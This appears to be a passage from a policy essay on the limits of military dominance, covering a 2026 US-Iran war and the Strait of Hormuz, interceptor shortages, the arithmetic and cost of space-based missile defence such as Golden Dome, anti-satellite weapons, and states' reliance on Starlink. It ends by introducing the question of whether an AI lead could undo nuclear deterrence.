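On 17 June Trump and Iran's president, Masoud Pezeshkian, signed a fourteen-point memorandum, as did the prime minister of Pakistan, which had mediated. NPR published the text (*Read the full text of Trump's preliminary U.S.-Iran agreement*, 2026). The memorandum declared the war over, reopened the strait, lifted the American blockade and started sixty days of talks on sanctions and the nuclear programme. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that the United States also immediately let Iran sell its oil freely, a major concession, and that officials said the text called on Iran to dilute its highly enriched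 uranium. According to Good Morning America, ships would pass without charge "for 60 days only". Iran, Oman and the other Gulf states would decide later who ran the strait.

Two weeks after the signing, negotiators in Doha were again discussing shipping, which they had supposedly settled, according to The Straits Times' *US, Iran talks conclude in Doha, focused on Strait of Hormuz* (2026). Iran wanted other countries to recognise its control of the Strait of Hormuz and planned to charge tolls from mid-August. On 8 July the ceasefire collapsed after Iran attacked commercial ships. The United States bombed Iranian targets and restored its blockade, and Iran attacked Bahrain, Kuwait, Oman, Jordan and Qatar.

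In August the United States began a campaign to cut Iran off from world trade, and the Iranian currency fell to a record low. In September the Houthis, an armed movement in Yemen allied with Iran, launched an offensive there, and in October they attacked Saudi airports. Diplomats kept meeting throughout. After his party lost control of Congress in November, Trump told CNN that new American attacks were "highly unlikely" if Iran made progress in the talks (Salem, *US and Iran are quietly negotiating as Middle East remains on edge*, 2026). By 7 December the talks had stalled again, the blockade was still in force, and Iran was still claiming attacks on ships (ABC News, *Iran live updates*, 2026).

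### What the bombing destroyed

Marco Rubio, the American secretary of state, gave four aims at the start of the war: to destroy Iran's air force, destroy its navy, severely reduce its ability to launch missiles, and destroy its missile and drone factories. Michael Froman, president of the Council on Foreign Relations, quotes the list in *The Victory of Asymmetry in the Iran War*, published in October, and judges that the war achieved much of it. Shuker, an Israeli researcher, and Milburn, a retired American marine officer, give the fullest figures for Iran's losses in *Outgunned, But Not Outplayed* (2026), but think that Iran came out ahead.

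| Rubio's aim | What Iran lost | What Iran could still use |
|---|---|---|
| Air force | Control of its own airspace | Some ability to threaten aircraft; the United States lost at least one F-15E |
| Navy | Nearly all of its conventional fleet | Mines, drones and missiles that can reach ships |
| Missile launching | About 380 of 480 launchers, and more than half of 2,500 missiles | About 100 launchers and 1,000 to 1,200 missiles |
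| Factories | Production sites across the country | Some capacity to restart missile production |

The number of missiles Iran has left is uncertain. Frank Rose, a former American arms control official, cites US intelligence estimates that Iran kept between 1,500 and 2,500 ballistic missiles, a range that does not overlap with Shuker and Milburn's. The estimates may differ partly because they cover different dates or different kinds of missile. The head of the Defense Intelligence Agency told Congress that Iran still had thousands of missiles and attack drones, according to Fox News. If the launcher figure is right, Iran has ten or more missiles per launcher, so launchers now limit it more than missiles do.

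Other officials described the aims differently. Michael Schmitt, an international lawyer, traces the changes in Just Security's *Clausewitz on Operation Epic Fury* (2026). Trump first urged Iranians to take over their government. Within days, Vance called regime change "incidental" to stopping Iran from getting a nuclear weapon. The White House later settled on four aims. It kept the two concerning Iran's missiles and navy, but replaced those concerning its air force and factories with cutting Iran's support for armed groups abroad and ensuring that it never got a nuclear weapon.

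Force could achieve most of Rubio's list. The destruction of the Iranian navy was a success for brute force, because sinking ships didn't require Iran's agreement and Iran had no way to prevent it. But cutting off armed groups and permanently giving up nuclear weapons both depend on decisions by an Iranian government. If the United States had kept to Rubio's list, it could have declared victory in April and withdrawn, provided Iran allowed it to.

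### Closing a strait without a navy

Iran had almost no navy left, but it closed the strait by frightening shipowners away. Froman writes that Iran discovered it could do this with relatively few missiles, drones and mines, and so gained a way to hurt economies around the world.

The closure caused the largest disruption of oil supplies on record. Shuker and Milburn report that the June memorandum brought prices down by more than 5%, but Brent crude, the main international benchmark, still cost about $20 a barrel more than before the war. Fertiliser, helium and plastics also ran short, and Shuker and Milburn expect effects on food prices well into 2027. According to Froman, the cost of energy at home led Trump to agree with Vladimir Putin in October on the sale of millions of barrels of Russian diesel, despite protests from Ukraine and European governments.

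The war harmed the United States through prices and elections, without Iranian weapons having to reach the country. By November it had cost the Pentagon $48.3 billion. If Washington valued everything it wanted from Iran at $500 billion, that spending alone would count as a loss of nearly 0.1 in the bargaining model, about ten times the loss assumed for a dominant state. Higher fuel prices would add to that loss.

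Washington might have prevented the closure of the Strait of Hormuz. According to Shuker and Milburn, the American military had known for decades that the strait was the main danger in a war with Iran. Two officials familiar with the early planning told NBC that the administration had underestimated Iran's willingness to close it, and that naval forces in position from the outset could probably have kept it open. If they are right, the closure is evidence of bad planning as much as of the limits of military power. But a state that must correctly predict how its rival will retaliate is still far from immune to retaliation.

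### Bases, allies and interceptors

The United States fights in the Gulf from other countries' territory, which gave Iran more targets. Iran attacked more than 15 American bases in the region. Its missiles and drones also hit an oil terminal in the United Arab Emirates, after which Kuwait and Saudi Arabia closed their airspace to American military aircraft. Saudi Arabia refused the use of its bases and airspace for Project Freedom, an American plan to escort tankers through the strait, even after Trump intervened personally, and Washington shelved the plan.

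Froman, citing his colleague Steven Cook, writes that Gulf governments accepted American bases for protection but that the bases now make them targets. By mid-October, 21 American service members and more than a thousand Iranian civilians had died in the war. The United States had also moved some forces out of damaged bases, while sending ships and marines to the region.

Iran's attacks made its neighbours less useful to Washington, but they also made Iran enemies. Saudi Arabia, the Emirates, Kuwait and Bahrain all struck back at Iran or at its allied militias in Iraq, and in August the Emirates, which had been one of Iran's main sources of imports, suspended trade with it.

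Defending the bases and the Gulf cities used up interceptor missiles that the United States cannot quickly replace. Patriot batteries shoot down aircraft and missiles as they approach a target, while THAAD batteries intercept ballistic missiles farther away and higher up. The figures below come from analysts at the think tank CSIS.

| | Patriot | THAAD |
|---|---|---|
| Interceptors before the war | 2,330 | 452 |
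| Interceptors left in late July | 759 to 827 | 234 to 278 |
| Share left | about a third | 52% to 62% |

In May, the United States was estimated to have fired 1,060 to 1,430 Patriots, according to Small Wars Journal. At the journal's price of $3.9 million each, those missiles cost about $4.1 billion to $5.6 billion. Stars and Stripes (2026) reported that the stock had fallen further by the end of July, after the fighting resumed. The analysts Mark Cancian and Chris Park warned that American and allied forces might have to take more risks over which missiles to intercept.

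Money can't refill the stock quickly. The United States received only 172 Patriot interceptors in the 2026 fiscal year, according to Axios' *Iran war drives multi-year missile defense gap* (2026). At that rate, replacing 1,000 would take almost six years. CSIS expected stocks to recover in 2029, assuming that production rose sharply and the war did not resume. Meanwhile, Ukrainian president Volodymyr Zelensky wrote to Trump asking for interceptors to use against Russian missiles. Froman adds that the shortage makes it harder to maintain American defences in the Pacific.

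Most of the interceptors worked, and without them many more people would have died. But their use also shows how a weaker state can hurt an opponent with much better weapons. Even when the defenders shot down an Iranian missile, they had fewer interceptors left for the next one or for an attack by someone else. How well cheap weapons would do against a richer or better prepared defender depends partly on how fast those weapons are spreading.

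### Bargaining after killing the leader

Killing Khamenei could have helped Washington if the government had collapsed or a frightened successor had complied, as Trump hoped Delcy Rodríguez would in Venezuela. Instead, Khamenei's son Mojtaba succeeded him, with the same aims and a stronger grievance, and much of the actual power passed to the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, the force that exists to protect the regime. In July, Mojtaba declared that "revenge is the will of the nation."

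Iran had prepared for such an attack. Shuker and Milburn describe the *mosaic defence*, a doctrine that the Revolutionary Guard adopted in 2005 after American forces had overthrown governments on both sides of Iran. It splits command among regional units that can keep fighting if the leadership in Tehran is dead or out of contact. A precise strike on the leaders of such an army leaves most of it working. This may also make a truce harder to keep, since units that can fight without orders may be slower to stop when told to. Nobody outside Iran can say whether that contributed to the attacks on ships in July.

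Schmitt argues that the killing also changed what the war was about for Iran. American officials planned a limited operation, but a government that has just lost its supreme leader to an air strike has little reason to believe the attackers want anything less than its destruction. He thinks this explains why Iran was willing to absorb such heavy losses and use every means it had.

The attackers also killed people who might have made a deal. Ali Larijani, the secretary of Iran's Supreme National Security Council, had been involved in the negotiations. Khamenei was hostile to the United States, but under him Iran suspended its work on a nuclear weapon in 2003 and accepted limits on its nuclear programme in 2015. His authority could have held Iran to a concession, whereas a new leader who owes his position to the Revolutionary Guard may not be able to concede as much.

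Even so, negotiation remained possible. Six weeks after the first strikes, Iranian officials were in Islamabad, led by the foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, and the speaker of parliament, and in June their president signed a memorandum. Killing Khamenei did not reduce the American need to bargain, though no one can know whether he would have agreed to more. Washington had sent two special envoys to the talks before the war, and afterwards it sent the vice president.

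### What neither side could take by force

By the summer the United States wanted three things from Iran that bombing could not provide: shipping through the strait, control of the highly enriched uranium Iran would need for a bomb, and a promise about the future, which only a surviving Iranian government could make. The International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN body that inspects nuclear sites, could not say how much uranium there was or where, so the Americans wanted Iran to admit inspectors, as AP's *Mediators working to broker US-Iran deal, but major hurdles remain* (2026) reported in September.

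Iran was equally unable to get what it wanted on its own. It could close the strait but not break the American blockade, and it could not force other countries to lift sanctions or release its money held abroad. Above all, it wanted a permanent end to the attacks. Shuker and Milburn describe Iranian demands for reparations and for American forces to leave the area.

Both sides therefore had something to trade, and by September they roughly agreed on what to exchange. *US and Iran discuss phased deal to reopen Hormuz* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that negotiators in New York were discussing a phased deal in which Iran would reopen the strait, the United States would lift its blockade, and sanctions relief would follow. AP reported that they disagreed over who should move first. The Baruch Plan failed over the same question in 1946.

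Each government had grounds to distrust the other. The United States left the 2015 nuclear agreement in 2018 although Iran was complying with it. In June 2025 Israel attacked Iran two months into a round of talks between Iran and the United States, and American bombers joined in. The attack of February 2026 came during the next round. Early in December Gulf News reported an Iranian warning under the headline *‘All negotiations with the US have ended up with war’*. Araghchi told reporters the same week that "there is no trust". American officials could point out that Iran had resumed attacking ships three weeks after signing a document meant to protect them.

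Reopening the strait in exchange for lifting the blockade ought to be the easier part of a deal, because either side can take back its concession within days if the other cheats, as both did in July. Uranium is harder because Iran can't undo the concession once it has shown inspectors where the material is and let them remove it. If the talks then fail, it has told its enemies where to bomb. Saddam faced a version of this problem in the 1990s. Overwhelming American strike power makes it worse, because Iran risks more by revealing anything when the United States can reliably destroy whatever it locates.

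### Who is winning

Analysts agree on most of the facts but disagree about which matter. Schmitt is the harshest critic of American strategy. He borrows the term *culminating point* from the Prussian strategist Carl von Clausewitz, meaning the point after which further attacks weaken the attacker's position. In his view, the United States passed it without having terms ready for Iran to accept. He argues that it then had to bargain for things it had enjoyed before the war, such as an open strait, and could expect nuclear limits no better than those of 2015. In August, in *Strategic Attack on Iran*, he called airpower "both essential and insufficient". In November, in *The Iran War*, he wrote that the United States had won nearly every engagement but was losing the war.

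Stam's *The firefight is won, but the war is lost* had reached a similar conclusion while the summer ceasefire was holding. Chatham House's *The wishful thinking behind the war with Iran* (2026) notes that Iran had neither collapsed nor capitulated.

Shuker and Milburn go further and argue that Iran won, because it aimed only to survive and had planned for twenty years to do so by making the war too expensive for others. Their strongest evidence is that the June memorandum required the United States to start lifting the blockade, withdrawing forces and releasing oil revenue before talks began on anything difficult. But on 14 July, six days after the ceasefire broke down, they published the claim that the war had ended on Iran's terms. The blockade soon cut off much of the money they expected to reach Tehran. With its currency collapsed and its ports closed, Iran does not look able to dictate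 peace terms.

Supporters of the war point to what Iran has lost. James Jeffrey, a former American ambassador to Iraq, argued in The Washington Institute's *Iran Didn’t Win the War* in June that the war should be judged together with the fighting since Hamas attacked Israel in October 2023. Iran's regional position weakened greatly over that period, and he thought the war might complete a successful effort to contain it. Matthew Kroenig, whose work on nuclear crises also stresses the value of superior force, conceded that the United States had not won by a knockout but said it had won on points. Daniel Larison, a critic of American interventions, replied to him in *War Isn’t Won on ‘Points’* (2026) that counting damage this way treats war as a video game.

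Larison's objection is fair if Washington wanted to change Iranian policy, but less so if it only wanted to weaken Iran. Lance Gordon makes the best case for the strikes on those terms. He argues, in Small Wars Journal's summary, that they have constrained Iran's nuclear, conventional and proxy forces for an indefinite time, much as the United States contained Iraq after 1991 without removing Saddam. Such a policy needs no agreement from Iran, since American aircraft would return whenever it rebuilt something important.

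The comparison is weakened by the fact that Saddam, unlike Iran, could not close the Strait of Hormuz whenever American aircraft bombed him. In the earlier example, the leader lost 0.01 of the prize with each yearly strike, or 0.2 in total. If retaliation raised the loss from each round to 0.05, the total would be 1, equal to the whole prize. Gordon's policy can therefore work only if the United States finds a way to keep the strait open, or if Iran decides that closing it hurts Iran more. The second is possible, since Iran's trade also suffers.

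Froman grants that Iran has fewer forces and a more strained economy, but says that if the war was meant to stop Iran projecting power abroad, it may have had the opposite effect. After the first ceasefire, he thought it was too soon to tell whether the war had served American interests. That caution was partly justified, because the fighting resumed a few weeks after people on either side declared a winner in June. Defense Priorities, a think tank that favours military restraint, says Iran's new leverage over the Strait of Hormuz will last, but that could change if Gulf states build more pipelines around the strait or a new deal settles who runs it.

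The war showed that control of the air and fast targeting do not always let a state do without its opponent's consent. The United States spent eight months looking for a deal with a country that had hardly any navy and could not defend its own airspace. But one war can't prove that no technological lead will ever be large enough. Iran sits beside a strait that much of the world depends on, and few other weak states have anything comparable. The United States also sent no army to take Tehran or the coast, and might have got more of what it wanted if it had, though with much greater losses.

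Believers in technological dominance can argue that the United States was missing a technical capability, though even with it, the country would still have needed someone in Iran to say where the uranium was. Iran could still do harm with mines, drones and perhaps 100 launchers. If the United States had been able to find and destroy all of them within hours, and shoot down whatever was launched, it would have faced a much weaker opponent in negotiations, but it has no system that can do this.

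## Can one state or company control orbit?

Orbit is the obvious place for a weapon that could hit any missile as it left the ground. A satellite can pass over every country without anyone's permission, and a state that kept its weapons in orbit would not need air bases in the Gulf. *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome* (Stein, Lewis and Lair, 2026) traces the idea to an American Air Force programme of 1961. Some people have gone further and argued that whoever controls space controls the Earth.

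### The high ground

In January 1958, three months after the Soviet Union launched the first satellite, Lyndon Johnson told his fellow Democratic senators that "control of space means control of the world." He imagined that whoever controlled space could cause droughts and floods and raise sea levels. Later that month an Air Force general, Homer Boushey, made a similar claim about the Moon. He wanted missiles there because the Soviets would have to fire at them more than two days before attacking the United States, losing any chance of surprise.

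The political scientist Everett Dolman made the fullest case for one state controlling orbit in *Astropolitik* (2002). The British geographer Halford Mackinder had argued that whoever ruled eastern Europe could command the centre of Eurasia, and from there the world. Dolman gave the same role to low Earth orbit, the region up to about 2,000 km. A rocket burns nearly all its fuel getting to orbit, so a weapon already there can intercept rivals' rockets on the way up. He urged the United States to leave the 1967 Outer Space Treaty, seize military control of low orbit at once, and admit only spacecraft whose owners had declared their missions. He compared this to how Athens and Britain once policed the sea, and expected the United States to keep space open for everyone's trade.

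Few officials would put it so bluntly, but the idea has survived. The American Foreign Policy Council's *Defense Dossier* (2025) calls dominance in orbit essential to protecting American interests on Earth.

### Seeing from orbit

Armed forces already rely on satellites for much of the kill chain, the steps from finding a target to striking it. Some photograph targets or find them by radar, and others pick up radio signals. Navigation satellites such as GPS guide bombs, and communications satellites carry the pictures and the orders. Infrared sensors in high orbits detect the heat of a missile launch within about a minute.

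A satellite stays up because it moves sideways so fast that the ground curves away beneath it as it falls. At a height of 500 km this requires a speed of about 7.6 km a second, which carries the satellite around the Earth in 95 minutes. The Earth takes a day to turn, so a low satellite can't stay over one place. The spot directly beneath it stays within 500 km of any given point on the ground for little more than two minutes at a time.

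Satellites farther out move more slowly. At about 35,800 km above the equator, one orbit takes exactly a day, so the satellite appears fixed in the sky. That suits a sensor that watches for launches, but a weapon at that height would take hours to come down.

A state with enough money can largely solve the problem for surveillance. A satellite's camera can see far to either side of its path, and a missed pass only delays the image. The National Reconnaissance Office, which runs American spy satellites, launched more than 200 of them between 2023 and 2025, and a fleet that size leaves only short gaps in coverage. Satellite surveillance therefore supports the part of premise 1 about seeing what a rival has, except for what the rival hides in tunnels. Striking from orbit is much harder, because a weapon has to be close to its target at the right moment.

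### Counting interceptors

A *space-based interceptor* is a weapon kept in orbit to destroy missiles in flight, usually a small rocket that rams them. The best time to hit an intercontinental missile is the boost phase, the three to five minutes when its engines are burning, because the exhaust is bright and the missile has not yet released its warheads and decoys.

Suppose an orbiting interceptor can reach a rising missile anywhere within 500 km. It covers a circle of about 785,000 square km (π × 500²). The Earth's surface is about 510 million square km, so it would take about 650 perfectly spaced interceptors to keep one within reach of every point. Nearly all of them would be too far from any given launch site to reach a missile fired there, a problem engineers call absenteeism. If an enemy fires ten missiles at once from the same area and the defender wants two shots at each, twenty interceptors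 must be within reach, and the total rises to about 13,000.

An interceptor flying at 4 km a second takes just over two minutes to cover the 500 km, and it cannot start until a person or software has detected the launch and worked out where the missile is going. The American Physical Society's *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2025) does this calculation in detail for two North Korean missiles, the liquid-fuelled Hwasong-15, which burns for 289 seconds, and the solid-fuelled Hwasong-18, which burns for about 170.

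| Missile and time allowed for a decision | Interceptors for 1 missile | For 10 missiles at once |
|---|---|---|
| Hwasong-15, none | 400 | 4,000 |
| Hwasong-15, 30 seconds | 500 | 5,500 |
| Hwasong-18, none | 1,600 | 16,000 |
| Hwasong-18, 30 seconds | 3,600 | 36,000 |

Interceptors can fly only about half as far before a Hwasong-18 burns out, so each covers a quarter of the area and the defender needs four times as many. The panel's interceptors can reach nearly 500 km against that missile, about the same as in the simple calculation, but the panel found that the defender would need 1,600 of them rather than 650. Its number is higher because satellites on crossing orbits bunch together in some places and spread out in others, and the panel required at least one to be in range at every moment.

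Giving a person 30 seconds to decide whether to fire more than doubles the number of interceptors needed against the Hwasong-18. A government can therefore manage with thousands fewer interceptors by letting software fire them, but Stein and colleagues point out that such a system might shoot down a peaceful space launch.

The panel's figures are also for a system that does not protect Alaska or the northern parts of the East Coast, the West Coast and the Midwest. A missile aimed at a nearer city reaches the speed it needs sooner, so the interceptor has less time to reach it.

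### Choosing the orbit

A defender can reduce the number of satellites needed by choosing their orbits well. A satellite whose orbit tilts 45 degrees from the equator never goes beyond 45 degrees north or south, and it spends more of its time near those limits, where it travels almost due east. At 40 degrees north, the latitude of northern North Korea, satellites in such orbits are about twice as dense as they would be if spread evenly over the globe. This lowers the simple estimate from 650 satellites to about 300 for one shot, and from 13,000 to about 6,000 for twenty.

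The American Physical Society's panel had already assumed 45-degree orbits, and thought that matching the orbits more closely to the launch sites might halve its interceptor totals. It doubted that a defender could get the full saving, because missiles aimed at different American cities pass through different latitudes. The saving also ties the defence to one opponent. Russia has silos as far north as 55 degrees, and interceptors that stay south of 45 degrees would miss the missiles there, though they would still threaten China's.

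The defender could also wait for midcourse, the 20 to 30 minutes when the warhead coasts through space. That would cut the number of interceptors needed from hundreds to dozens, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *24 Space-Based Missile Defense Satellites Cannot Defend Against ICBMs*. But the reason for putting interceptors in orbit was to get close to the missile early, and waiting gives that up. A light decoy also flies just like a warhead in the vacuum of space.

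### The cost of a shield

The *cost-exchange ratio* is how much one side must spend to counter each dollar the other side spends on weapons. The American Physical Society estimated that deploying 5,500 interceptors, enough to stop ten Hwasong-15 missiles while leaving time to decide whether to fire, would cost $100 billion to $180 billion. That is $10 billion to $18 billion per missile, but each extra missile costs the attacker about $20 million. The ratio is between 500 and 900 to one, which the society rounds to 1,000.

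Its prices date from 2012, and spaceflight has become much cheaper since. Stein and colleagues use a launch price of about $4,200 per kilogram and $1.3 million per interceptor, a best case that they consider unlikely. At those prices, and with the society's estimate of 600 kg for each interceptor and its housing, the 5,500 interceptors would cost about $21 billion, and the ratio would be roughly 100 to one.

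A bad cost ratio matters less when the defender is much richer. The American economy is about a thousand times the size of North Korea's, so even at 1,000 to one the United States could keep up by spending the same share of its income. At 100 to one it could keep up easily, provided the system worked and North Korea did not deliver its weapons another way, such as by ship. China's economy is more than half the size of America's, so either ratio would be ruinous against China.

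### Golden Dome

In January 2025, President Trump ordered a shield against every kind of missile from any enemy. In May he said the system, which he calls Golden Dome, would cost $175 billion and take three years. General Michael Guetlein, who runs the programme, has since raised the figure to $185 billion, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *CBO Estimates Golden Dome at $1.2 Trillion, Space-Based Interceptors Biggest Cost* (2026).

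In May 2026 the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which estimates the cost of policies for Congress, put the price of a system that would meet the order at $1.2 trillion over 20 years. Interceptors in orbit accounted for about 60% of that. According to TWZ's *7,800 Interceptors In Space At Core Of $1.2 Trillion Golden Dome Cost*, CBO assumed 7,800 interceptors, enough to engage ten missiles at once, at an average of $22 million each. They have to orbit so low that thin air drags them down within about five years, so keeping 7,800 up for 20 years would take about 30,000. Without the interceptors in orbit, the cost would fall to $448 billion, Defense One (2026) reported, but the system would no longer meet Trump's order.

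Guetlein rejects such estimates. He told lawmakers that outsiders "just take the cost of a legacy system and they multiply it out" (Michigan Public, *Trump's proposed 'Golden Dome' estimated to cost $1.2 trillion*, 2026). His own figure covers ten years rather than twenty, and he may be planning a smaller system. Tom Karako, a missile defence expert at CSIS, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that CBO's staff don't know what Golden Dome will cost, "and to their credit, they say so." The Pentagon has refused to brief them, which makes it hard for them to know.

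Other supporters say that sceptics are recycling objections from the 1980s, when President Reagan wanted a similar shield. The magazine Aerospace America made this complaint in 2025, within weeks of Trump's order. Reusable rockets have weakened one of those objections by making launches far cheaper. But CBO had already assumed that launches would cost $500 per kilogram, about an eighth of today's price, and they still made up less than 5% of the total. Nearly all the money goes on building the interceptors, so the case for them now depends on mass production. Booz Allen Hamilton, a consulting firm, has proposed 2,000 small ones for about $25 billion, but the physicist David Wright has calculated that they would be far too light to do the job.

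Guetlein has narrowed the first goal. According to the Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026), he said in September that the first stage would link existing systems by 2028 to stop a surprise attack on American leaders or an attack by a "rogue nation". Newer technologies would follow by 2035. Twelve companies passed ground tests of parts for space-based interceptors over the summer, and flight tests start in 2027. Guetlein has also told Congress that he won't produce these interceptors unless he can do so affordably.

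Congress gave Golden Dome nearly $25 billion in 2025, but its next budget is in doubt. DefenseScoop's *CR not slowing Golden Dome progress, deputy director argues* (2026) reported in November that senators had criticised the Pentagon for seeking most of the money outside the regular budget and wanted an independent cost estimate. Later that month the White House asked Congress to let it spend another $5 billion under stopgap funding, according to Aviation Week's *Golden Dome, Munitions Funding Protections Needed* (2026).

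Even the narrower goal is ambitious. Frederick Lamb and Laura Grego, who led the American Physical Society's study, write in *Golden Dome Is Technologically and Financially Infeasible* (2026) that there is no prospect of stopping a major Russian or Chinese attack for the foreseeable future. They cite estimates that a limited strike by either country, meant only to frighten Washington, could involve a dozen missiles with 60 warheads, and that one Russian submarine could launch 16 missiles with about 100 warheads. Either attack would be more than CBO's 7,800 interceptors could engage at once. Russia and China still worry about a partial shield, mainly because it could intercept the few missiles left after an American first strike.

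### Weapons that stop satellites

On 14 September 2026 Troy Meink, the secretary of the Air Force, said that the United States "now has on-orbit space control weapons" that can defend its forces. According to SpacePolicyOnline's *Meink* (2026), no American official had publicly said this before. When asked for details, he said that he had chosen the phrase carefully and would stand by it. Victoria Samson of the Secure World Foundation, which tracks such weapons, guessed that he meant jammers, which Russia and China already have.

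Any interceptor that can hit a missile can also hit a satellite or a rocket carrying one. Dolman's blockade would be much easier than a missile shield, because a rocket takes eight or nine minutes to put a satellite in orbit, and satellites go up from known sites, one or a few rockets at a time. An interceptor with a little over six minutes to fly could reach 1,500 km, so by a simple calculation, about 70 could cover the whole Earth. A few hundred interceptors would be almost useless against a nuclear attack, but they might stop every other country from launching satellites.

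The blockade is vulnerable to attack from below. A small rocket aimed at a passing satellite doesn't have to reach orbital speed, so its engine can burn for a much shorter time. If it burned for 60 seconds and the defender took 30 seconds to respond, interceptors could fly only 120 km before the engine shut off. Keeping just one within reach everywhere would take more than 11,000 interceptors. A 1990 study at Lawrence Livermore, an American weapons laboratory, estimated that small ground-launched weapons had a cost advantage of about 40 to one over undefended interceptors. Stein and colleagues caution that the weapons China and Russia have since tested probably cost much more than the ones in that study.

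### Answers open to rivals

A rival that wants to defeat satellites can choose among several methods, and most of them would also hurt somebody else.

Jamming is the mildest way to interfere with a satellite. A transmitter on the ground drowns the satellite's signal in noise, and the effect ends when the transmitter stops. Jamming mostly affects others nearby, such as airliners that lose GPS, or the jammer's own troops if they use the same signals. The effects of hacking can spread further. When Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, its hackers disabled modems on the Viasat satellite network that Ukrainian forces used, which also cut the remote connection to about 5,800 wind turbines in Germany.

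Lasers can dazzle a satellite's sensors with almost no harm to anyone else. Russia said in 2019 that it had deployed a mobile laser called Peresvet with at least five of its mobile missile divisions. China also has laser sites.

**Anti-satellite missiles** smash their targets into fragments that can hit other satellites at more than 10 km a second. At that speed, even a marble-sized piece can wreck a spacecraft. China, the United States, India and Russia have each destroyed one of their own satellites this way since 2007. Debris from Russia's test in November 2021 endangered the crew of the International Space Station, including Russians. Debris from low orbits falls back within months or years, but fragments from China's 2007 test, at a height of about 850 km, are still in orbit and will be for decades.

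The United States has the most satellites and so has the most to lose. China now has a crewed space station and growing satellite networks, which give it more reason for caution than it had in 2007. North Korea has almost nothing in orbit, and in February 2026 its ruling party set the goal of acquiring "special assets" for attacking satellites.

**Close-approach satellites** can do damage without leaving debris. China's SJ-21 has an arm that can grapple other spacecraft, and a Russian satellite has recently moved close to a commercial radar satellite owned by the Finnish company Iceye. Such a craft could push, block or blind its target, or carry explosives as a "space mine". An attack is hard to tell from a repair mission until it happens. But these satellites are poor weapons against thousands of targets because they have to approach them one by one.

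A nuclear explosion in orbit could disable thousands of satellites. It would damage those within its line of sight at once, and the radiation it left behind would wear out others over the following weeks and months. In 1962 an American test 400 km above the Pacific crippled at least six satellites, when only a couple of dozen were in orbit. American officials say that Russia is developing such a weapon. Using it would destroy Russian and Chinese satellites along with American ones, so the threat is most believable from a government that is already losing a war.

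Rivals can also weaken a missile shield without touching a satellite. The American physicist Richard Garwin calculated that a missile could burn out in 100 seconds if it were only about 5% heavier. Interceptors that fly at 4 km a second and launch 30 seconds after the missile can reach 640 km if it burns for 190 seconds, as China's silo-based ones may. If it burns for 100 seconds, they can reach only 280 km, so the defender needs about five times as many. A rival can also build more missiles, or launch cheap dummies to use up the interceptors.

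Samson, discussing American weapons in orbit, told SpacePolicyOnline that the United States "stands to lose the most" if there is fighting in space, because it depends on space more than anyone else. General Chance Saltzman, as head of the Space Force, countered that America's opponents had already put weapons in space and that the United States must restore the balance to deter them. These arguments can both be right, because weapons in orbit might deter attacks on satellites but would not let their owner fight there without losing some of the satellites its armed forces depend on.

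### Whose satellites?

SpaceX, which Elon Musk controls, has about 10,500 satellites in its Starlink internet network, well over half of all those in operation. In 2024 it also carried out about half of the world's orbital launches. According to figures that Stein and colleagues cite, a Falcon 9 launch can cost SpaceX as little as $15 million, or about $860 per kilogram, while a customer pays $74 million. A competitor that wants to build its own network must pay SpaceX's price, which can be about five times what the launch costs SpaceX, or find another rocket.

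Governments built the space systems of the Cold War and kept them to themselves. In an interview with Hendrix (2026), *Steve Feldstein on Bytes, Bullets, Blood and Borders*, Feldstein, of the Carnegie Endowment, contrasted that closed world with the open market in which Ukraine could buy technology for its defence. Moalem (2026), in *Spacepower without ownership*, argues that most states now fight using space systems they don't control. Moalem, a former officer in the Israeli Air Force's space branch, includes Israel among his examples. In June 2025 Israel's Arrow 3 interceptors destroyed Iranian missiles above the atmosphere, but Israel's ability to fight in space still depended heavily on the United States.

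Moalem distinguishes dependence from vulnerability. A state that relies on someone else's satellites becomes vulnerable when it has no good substitute and the provider changes the terms or comes under attack. Ukraine has experienced this several times. Two days after Russia invaded, Ukraine's digital minister asked Musk on Twitter for Starlink. Musk switched the service on within hours, and it became the main means of communication for many Ukrainian units.

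In September 2022 Ukraine wanted to send explosive drone boats against the Russian fleet in Crimea. Starlink did not work there, and Musk refused an emergency request to turn it on, later saying that doing so would have made SpaceX complicit in a major act of war. His biographer, Walter Isaacson, first wrote that Musk had switched off working coverage, then corrected this. Reuters reported in July 2025, however, that Musk had ordered a shutdown at about the same time in parts of southern Ukraine, including Kherson, during a Ukrainian counteroffensive. Soldiers reportedly lost contact with their drones, and an attempt to surround a Russian position stalled. SpaceX called the report inaccurate. In early 2023 the company's president, Gwynne Shotwell, said publicly that it had taken steps to limit Ukraine's use of Starlink for controlling drones.

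Governments can use the same kind of leverage. In March 2025, after a public quarrel between Presidents Trump and Zelensky, the United States suspended intelligence sharing with Ukraine and cut off Ukraine's access to commercial satellite images that Washington paid for. Ukraine agreed to an American ceasefire proposal about a week later, and Washington restored both. Musk wrote that month that Ukraine's "entire front line would collapse" if he turned Starlink off, though he said he would never do it.

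Musk's power is limited because SpaceX needs American licences and sells to the Pentagon, and because other governments can obstruct it. When he offered Starlink to aid groups in Gaza in October 2023, Israel objected. He agreed not to operate there without its approval, and the service started in a single hospital the following year. He has been freer to act where the local government opposes Washington. In June 2025, after Iran restricted its internet during Israel's attack, he announced that Starlink was working there.

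SpaceX has also cut off a major power's soldiers from Starlink. Russian units in Ukraine had been using smuggled terminals, some of them on attack drones. In February 2026 SpaceX and the Ukrainian government began to allow only registered terminals to connect, and many Russian units immediately lost their communications. Few states could have done this to the Russian army, and Russia had no quick way to respond. But SpaceX could do it only because the Russians had come to rely on an American service. China's armed forces do not use Starlink, and China is launching thousands of satellites for its own networks.

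## Could a lead in AI cancel a rival's nuclear deterrent?

Russia could not quickly replace the Starlink terminals its soldiers lost in February 2026, but it still had nuclear missiles that no satellite company could switch off. Nuclear missiles are the hardest test of premise 2, that a rival can neither stop the leader's attacks nor hurt it in return. Some people who work on AI expect it to take away even a rival's second-strike capability.

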